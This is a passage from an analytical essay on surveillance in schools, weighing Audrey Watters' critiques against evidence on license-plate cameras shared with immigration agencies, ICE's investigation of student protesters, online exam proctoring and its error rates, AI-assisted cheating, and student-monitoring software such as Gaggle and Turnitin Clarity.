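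Even that number needs some care, because one sheriff's office in Indiana accounted for 238 of the searches and a Texas police department said it had chosen the label by mistake. But police in Carrollton, Georgia, confirmed that they had run searches because Homeland Security asked them to, and a constable in Galveston, Texas, said his deputies' searches had led to several arrests. Since each search covers every camera in the shared network, a school's camera may not have helped with any of those arrests.

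The 74 found no evidence that school districts used the cameras for immigration enforcement or knew that others did. In the Huffman district, near Houston, the campus police chief's administrative assistant had given Border Patrol access. Flock says that ICE cannot access its data directly and that customers decide what to share. In 2026 it added a setting that turns off all sharing with federal agencies, according to Hurkadli and Stewart. Few parents would object to some uses of the network, such as when Carrollton's officers used it to rescue a kidnapped one-year-old.

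This use of license plate data fits the pattern Watters had described, though license plates are not student records. Schools bought the cameras to deal with problems like speeding and vandalism on campus, and outsiders used the data to look for immigrants. Unlike with SEVIS, a district could have prevented this by not sharing the data or not buying the cameras.

### Student activists and a list of names

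Watters' third group was political dissidents. In March 2025 ICE arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a Syrian-born permanent resident and recent Columbia University graduate who had been a prominent pro-Palestinian activist there. In *AI as School Monitor and Measurement*, an issue of her newsletter, Watters cited an Axios report that the State Department planned to use AI to identify students who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terror groups. She added that companies had been selling schools software that sifts students' data for "risks", including "radicalization", for well over a decade.

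That July, Peter Hatch, a senior ICE official, told a federal court in Boston that the agency had formed a "Tiger Team" to investigate student protesters. ICE had found many of its names on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that catalogs students and faculty it considers anti-Israel, and the team worked from a list of about 5,000 people on the site. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs, reported the testimony in *DHS Tiger Team Scrutinizing Student Protesters Was Told to Investigate 5,000 Names*, and Good Morning America's *DHS investigated 5,000 student protesters listed on doxxing website* gave a similar account. The team compiled around 200 reports, according to the institute's summary, *Landmark Trial Ends With Court’s Ruling to Come*.

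Watters was right that the government would pursue student dissidents. But investigators took the names mainly from a public website, so deleting a school's own data would not have removed anyone from that list.

Her warning about political hacking has proved more accurate. In July 2025, in Second Breakfast's *The Prime Directive*, she discussed a hacker, described in a headline as "violently racist", who claimed to be the source of a *New York Times* story about the college application of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. Watters thought the bigger story was that the hacker had records of the racial background of millions of students. This is close to what she had asked her Richmond audience to imagine. Data minimization would have helped, because hackers can't steal data on past applicants' race from a university that has deleted it.

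The comparison with Nazi Germany also came up in a legal dispute over university records. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, subpoenaed contact details for Jewish employees at the University of Pennsylvania while investigating antisemitism there. AP's *Judge orders UPenn to turn over records of Jewish employees* (2026) reported that Judge Gerald Pappert mostly upheld the subpoena in March 2026 but ruled that Penn need not reveal anyone's affiliation with a specific group. According to CNN, he called comparisons with the Holocaust "unfortunate and inappropriate" because the agency had an understandable purpose in trying to reach people who might have experienced or witnessed antisemitism.

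The agency dropped the subpoena in July, though Wiessner (2026) noted in *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names in antisemitism probe* that its wider investigation could continue. In October a faculty group won an appeal that vacated Pappert's order, as Unglesbee (2026) reported in *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*. Pappert judged the list by the original reason for making it, which does not answer Watters' argument in Richmond that the reason can change once the list exists.

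### Uses that are still mostly feared

Software meant to protect schoolchildren could get immigrant students deported. Woelfel (2025) explained how in *Unique Civil Rights Risks for Immigrant K-12 Students on the AI-Powered Campus*. About 620,000 undocumented students attend American schools. Monitoring software might flag a suicide attempt so that a counselor can help, but immigration officials can refuse a visa renewal or re-entry because of a mental health condition that endangers the student. Unfounded accusations can also have consequences, and the government does not provide lawyers in immigration court for people who cannot afford them.

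Before Trump's second term began, Woelfel wrote about what could happen. By September 2026, Hurkadli and Stewart referred to several recorded instances of immigration officers contacting students after monitoring software flagged their activity, but did not say what happened to the students. Watters raised the possibility in 2017 that a student's immigration status could be inferred from other school data. That remains a fear, and neither the camera logs nor the SEVIS testimony shows anyone doing it. Many legislatures took the general risk seriously. *At least 23 states considered laws governing ICE and schools this year* (Pate, 2026) described lawmakers trying to update the patchwork of policies that educators rely on when agents arrive.

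### Data that exposes inequality

The best argument against deleting school data is that the people Watters wants to protect also need it. A school that does not record race cannot show whether it suspends Black students more often than white ones, and parents who suspect it does will have trouble proving it. Watters accepted in 2015 that the public should have figures like these.

Watters made the point more strongly in the March 2025 newsletter. The Education Department had just announced 1,300 layoffs. Most of the staff of its research wing were losing their jobs, and the future of the national tests known as "the nation's report card" was in doubt. Watters noted that the federal government had begun collecting education statistics in 1870, and that people had used such data to expose inequality since at least *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. She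 thought this was why the administration wanted to get rid of the data.

This is consistent with telling schools to delete their data if she is defending public totals and attacking files on individuals. A suspension rate by race can embarrass a district without helping ICE find anyone. Leonie Haimson, inBloom's leading opponent, drew this distinction in a statement that Ravitch published. She opposed a national student database and argued that federal surveys could supply the statistics people needed.

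Watters comes close to distinguishing totals from records of individual students. In the newsletter she predicted that measurement would continue in a privatized and "personalized" form, with constant monitoring of each student replacing a shared effort to judge how schools are doing. But her contrast is mainly between public and private control, and she doesn't say that totals are acceptable because they identify nobody. Totals also depend on individual records, because to calculate a suspension rate by race, a school has to record each student's race and each suspension, at least until it has done the count. Her position would be more workable if it included rules for that period, such as sending only totals to the government and deleting the individual entries after a fixed time.

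The Richmond talk makes the distinction harder for her to adopt. The census produces the kind of public statistics that she defended in 2025, yet in 2017 she presented it as a way for the state to manage people by race. If totals are worth defending, then the main danger in the German census was that officials kept a card for each person and matched it with other files. That is a stronger reason to control the use of individual returns than to object to the count.

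## Online proctoring and pandemic remote learning

In spring 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic closed campuses, and universities had to examine students at home. Many bought online proctoring, in which software, a person watching through a webcam, or both supervise a remote exam. Three vendors, Proctorio, ProctorU and ExamSoft, together supervised more than 30 million tests during the pandemic, according to The Georgetown Voice (2022), a student publication. Watters called the software "some of the most outrageous 'cop shit' in schools right now", in a passage quoted in *Students needed more support, not more surveillance* (2021), a MetaFilter discussion thread.

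### How a proctored exam works

The student installs the software, often as a browser extension. She holds a photo ID up to the webcam, and some products compare it with a "faceprint", a set of measurements of her face. Some also require a room scan, in which she films her surroundings to show she has no notes or helpers. The software then locks the browser so she cannot open another tab or program. While she works, it records her through the webcam and microphone and may log her keystrokes and location.

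*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes how Proctorio's software checks the recording of each student for signs of possible cheating, such as pasted text, noise, eye movement or a second face. The software weights these signs according to settings the instructor can change and gives each student a suspicion level from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as high by default. It also counts "abnormalities", ways the student differed from the group's average. The instructor receives the recording with the suspicious moments marked and decides whether the student cheated.

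Few instructors have time to watch every recording. Eindhoven University of Technology recommended that staff always review the 20% of students with the highest suspicion levels, which means staff would review that many students even if nobody cheated.

### Watters' three talks of 2020

In April 2020 Watters spoke to a master's class in e-learning at Cork Institute of Technology, in Ireland. Digital Humanities Now's *School Work and Surveillance* (2020) reprints the opening of her text. She said people now wanted her to reassure them that ed-tech would improve by the autumn, but she couldn't. Technology that schools had once treated as optional, she said, was now compulsory, "under some of the worst possible circumstances". She expected surveillance to be one of the most important trends of the coming years, because it already had been for a very long time. In another passage, preserved in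 Read Write Respond's *School Work and Surveillance*, she argued that surveillance falls unevenly, since only some schools have metal detectors, call the police over discipline or track what students do online at home.

In July she took part in a webinar on "anti-surveillance ed-tech". Hack Education's *Building Anti-Surveillance Ed-Tech* (2020) borrows the term "cop shit" from Jeffrey Moro, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland. Moro used it for any teaching technique or technology that "presumes an adversarial relationship between students and teachers". His examples included plagiarism detectors and software that tracks students' every move.

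Watters made her most direct attack on proctoring in her December talk, at a fundraiser for Ian Linkletter, whom Proctorio was suing. In the version Hack Education published, she said that a school that adopts proctoring maintains "a pedagogical practice based on mistrust, surveillance, and punishment". She thought proctoring harmed all students, but especially those whom schools already put at a disadvantage.

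### Proctorio's suit against Linkletter

Linkletter was a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia. In June 2020 he publicly criticized how Proctorio and its chief executive had handled a student's complaint. That August he set up a test course with himself as the instructor, which gave him access to the company's training videos, and posted links to seven of them on Twitter. The videos were unlisted on YouTube, so only people with the link could find them. Proctorio sued for breach of confidence and copyright infringement, and obtained an injunction without notifying him.

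Linkletter asked the courts to dismiss the case as an attempt to silence a critic. In 2022 a judge removed parts of the claim and narrowed the injunction, but let the rest go ahead. Proctorio had alleged that the links would help students cheat and benefit its competitors. The appeal court upheld the judge's decision in *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, where Fenlon (2023) noted that he had acknowledged having no concrete evidence of how either might happen. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal (*Ian Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, 2024).

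In November 2025 Downes (2025) reported that Proctorio had submitted a consent order dismissing the whole suit. The injunction remains, but Linkletter said he can still criticize the company and link to its public videos. He put the cost of the case at "my life savings ten times over". The courts had decided only that the case could proceed, so they never ruled on whether he had done anything wrong. UBC had banned Proctorio, with narrow exceptions, in March 2021, according to BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025).

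### Detection and deterrence

Bergmans and colleagues ran a controlled test of Proctorio at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to sit a mock exam, and told six to cheat by technical means of their own choosing, five to act nervously and 19 to behave normally. The cheaters used virtual machines (a second computer simulated inside the first), audio calls and WhatsApp. Proctorio's software flagged none of them. Staff who reviewed the recordings, without knowing who had which role, caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The researchers then adjusted the settings to try to expose each cheater, but still could not detect three of the six. They compared proctoring to a placebo, which works only because people believe in it.

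This was a small trial with unusually skilled cheats. Software that could catch four in ten such students would still miss all six in about one trial in 20. A Proctorio spokesperson pointed Motherboard, a technology news site, to three other studies with larger samples, but Motherboard noted that these relied on surveys or statistical models of cheating rates rather than controlled experiments. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), a survey of instructors, 11 of the 26 respondents who used proctoring agreed that it reduced cheating and 11 disagreed.

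Proctoring could still be useful if it deters cheating. Alessio, Malay and colleagues compared 147 students in sections of one online course and found that those with proctoring scored 17 points lower on average. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, describe a larger comparison by Dendir and Maxwell of 648 students in two online courses. Scores were lower with webcam proctoring, by 18.6 percentage points in economics and 13.5 in geography.

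Some of that gap is probably due to cheating that the cameras prevented, but some may be due to the stress of being on camera. *Examining the Examiners* (2021) points out that the scores don't show how much each contributed, and it cites a webcam study that found no significant difference in scores. The case for deterrence is therefore better than the case for detection, though the deterrent may weaken as students learn how little cheating the software catches.

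### Who gets the wrong flags

Even when proctoring software detects most cheating, most of the students it flags may be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 students cheat on an exam, and that the software flags 80 percent of the cheaters and 10 percent of everyone else. It flags 40 cheaters and 95 of the 950 honest students, so a flagged student is more than twice as likely to be honest as to have cheated.

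The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 500 of the 1,000 students cheat, the same software flags 400 cheats and 50 honest students, so almost nine flags in ten are correct. A careful instructor can dismiss many of the wrong flags, but the students are under suspicion until she does. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students who had taken exams through Proctorio and found that they felt anxious and feared being wrongly flagged.

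Watters' claim about disadvantage implies that proctoring software wrongly flags some students more often than others. Some evidence supports this. In the Twente trial, Proctorio's software did not flag the audio of students who cheated by phone, but it did flag students in noisy surroundings, as Motherboard reported. A student who shares a small home with children would be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one with a quiet room.

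Skin tone also matters, because software that has trouble detecting a dark face in poor light may record the student as absent. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, compared the software's ratings of several hundred students at one American university. Students with darker skin were significantly more likely to be flagged for instructor review, and women with the darkest skin fared worst. The study covered only one product at one university, and vendors may have improved their software since. In 2025, however, Brock University in Ontario warned its staff against buying a tool that disproportionately flags darker-skinned students, according to BCcampus.

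Higdon and Butler (2022) recount in *Entering the Resistance Phase of the Surveillance Education Cycle* that in August 2022 a federal judge ruled for Aaron Ogletree, a Cleveland State University student, finding that a room scan of his home before an exam violated the US Constitution. The scans may also not be very useful. The Twente reviewers found that students moved the camera too fast and blurred the image, or failed to show their desks.

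### Cheating as a "narrative"

Watters did not accept that universities needed proctoring. In the December talk she called the idea of rampant cheating "a nifty narrative" that people had peddled for ages, and said that much of ed-tech rested on it. *Toward Abolishing Online Proctoring* applies her phrase "the edtech imaginary" to the vendors' sales talk. She used the phrase to mean the stories people invent "to explain the necessity of technology".

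The evidence is mostly against Watters on how common cheating is. Topaz and Bahl report that, in surveys reviewed by Newton and Essex, 29.9 percent of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 percent during it. Newton and Essex thought the surveys probably understated the problem. Requests for help on the "homework help" site Chegg in five science and technology subjects rose 196 percent from April–August 2019 to the same months of 2020.

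Other evidence suggests that cheating did not always change scores much. An analysis of 49 studies of ability tests found that people without a proctor scored only 0.20 standard deviations higher. Chan and Ahn compared students' scores on unproctored online exams with their scores on proctored in-person work, across 18 courses and about 2,000 students. The scores had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either rare or ineffective. Newton disputed this because students in their study scored 0.4 standard deviations higher without a proctor, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions.

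Watters has a stronger claim if she means that vendors benefit from the fear of cheating. They do, and the worked example shows that their flags are mostly right only if many students cheat, so the dispute matters to them. But universities have their own reasons to worry about cheating. Bergmans and colleagues, who had a low opinion of Proctorio's software, also wrote that without reliable tests a diploma "essentially becomes worthless". An instructor with classes of more than 1,000 wrote in the MetaFilter thread that many students preferred Proctorio to a live video call in which the instructor watched them. The instructor also felt that doing nothing was unfair to honest students.

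### From Skinner's crib to the webcam

Watters traced proctoring back to behaviorism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner that studies and shapes observable behavior through reward and reinforcement. Much of the December talk is about the "air crib" Skinner built for his second child in 1944, a large metal box with a safety-glass front, warm enough for the baby to go without clothes. Skinner boasted that it cut the time spent caring for her to about an hour and a half a day. The public was unenthusiastic, partly because a magazine titled his article "Baby in a Box", which recalled the boxes in which he trained rats and pigeons.

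Skinner had the idea for his teaching machine in 1953, after visiting the same daughter's fourth-grade class. Watters cited two psychologists who argue that both inventions failed because people thought they would displace a human relationship. She doubted that anyone had really rejected the ideas, which companies keep repackaging for home, work and school. Skinner believed that a teacher could observe learning by monitoring behavior and improve it by engineering behavior, and Watters thought that much of the surveillance in ed-tech comes from this belief. She went further, saying that "all behaviorist technologies are surveillance technologies".

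The premise is partly right, because a machine cannot reward an answer without registering it. But registering an answer is surveillance only if someone else can see it or keep it. A mechanical quiz that shows a child whether she is right, and stores nothing, shapes her behavior without revealing her answers to anyone else. The premise fits the air crib even less well. As Watters describes it, the crib saved laundry and labor, and it neither recorded what the baby did nor rewarded her for it.

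Proctoring is also an odd descendant of Skinner's work, because it teaches nothing and relies on the threat of punishment, which Skinner considered a poor way to change behavior. Teachers also supervised exams long before he was born. But Watters' criticism of proctoring does not depend on that descent. Like a behaviorist, the vendor uses a student's visible behavior as a guide to something it cannot see, and a glance away from the screen is weak evidence of cheating.

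### Turning the cameras off

downes.ca's *Building Anti-Surveillance Ed-Tech* (2020) summarizes the remedies in her July talk: "do not collect data, turn off the cameras, rethink 'openness', trust." She disliked the word "building" in the title, because she thought that schools first had to dismantle the surveillance they already had.

Universities could do without online proctoring even in 2020. The University of Twente decided early in the pandemic not to rely on it. Instructors can instead set oral exams, give each student a different version of the questions or ask for a pledge of honesty. Each of these has drawbacks, and oral exams are hardly practical for a class of 1,000.

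Trusting students has become harder since then, because anyone with a take-home exam can now ask an AI to answer it. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, let his class take a closed-book midterm at home after a shooting on campus. Enrollment in the course, usually about 30, reached 86, and the average score was 96 out of 100. Many papers proved one result by the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the questions. He then held the final in person. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the final, and the average for the remaining 59 fell from 95.7 to 48.8.

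Topaz and Bahl found almost no relationship between the students' two scores, with a correlation of 0.06. If anxiety or a harder final explained the drop, they would have expected a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7, since the better students should still have done better. They caution that a final on substantially different material could have had the same effect, and that they cannot tell from the scores which students cheated, if any. But given both the scores and the identical proofs, widespread cheating is the most likely explanation.

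Serrano's solution was a traditional exam room, and other universities are moving the same way. Princeton's scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 to 49 in a year. An exam room shows little of the trust in students that Watters asks for, but it does fit her call to collect less data, because an invigilator doesn't take faceprints or record students' bedrooms. Exam rooms don't help students who live far from a campus, and for them the choice is still between trust and webcam monitoring.

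### Suicide alerts and the care claim

Watters told her Richmond audience in 2017 that educators "confused surveillance for care", and she returned to this point in a webinar in July 2020. Contact North's announcement of the webinar, *Building Anti-Surveillance Ed-Tech! In Conversation with Audrey Watters* (2020), argues that caring means trusting, and that trusting means "being able to turn off a controlling gaze". Proctoring is an easy case for this argument, because its main purpose is to protect grades. The hardest case is software such as Gaggle, which scans what children write in their school accounts for signs of suicide or violence and alerts staff. A suicidal child who tells nobody may need someone to notice, and trusting her will not be enough.

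Gaggle's alerts are often wrong. In Lawrence, Kansas, the software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, AP reported in August 2025. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. But officials took about 400 alerts more seriously, and a needless talk with a counselor does less harm than a false accusation of cheating.

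The harm is much greater when an alert goes beyond the counselor, as it did for the students whom immigration officers contacted after a flag. AP also described a 13-year-old in Tennessee who spent a night in jail after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke. The records are also a risk. In Vancouver, Washington, reporters from AP and The Seattle Times asked about the software in 2025 and received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents by accident. The reporters found no independent research showing that the software lowers suicide rates.

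Watters' claim is too strong if it means surveillance can never be part of care. An alert that brings a counselor to a suicidal child is a form of care, and a school that switches the software off will miss some of those children. But the alert only helps if someone suitable responds. A school that buys the software and sends its alerts to the police, or has too few counselors to answer them, has made the mistake she described.

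### Turnitin Clarity

In 2025 Watters criticized Turnitin Clarity, a program that records how a student writes an essay. Turnitin is best known for plagiarism detection, one of Moro's examples in 2020. Clarity extends monitoring from exams to ordinary coursework, and Watters's earlier objection about mistrust applies to it too.

The best argument for Clarity is that a finished essay no longer shows who wrote it. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of essays by non-native English speakers. Detectors have since improved, and a 2026 comparison of four detectors found few false positives, but its authors still advised against using them as the only evidence in serious cases. A record of the drafting could clear a student whose essay was wrongly flagged.

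But the record can also be misread. A student who drafts on paper and then types up the draft may appear to be copying from a chatbot. A university could let students choose whether to keep a record, but those who declined might seem to have something to hide.
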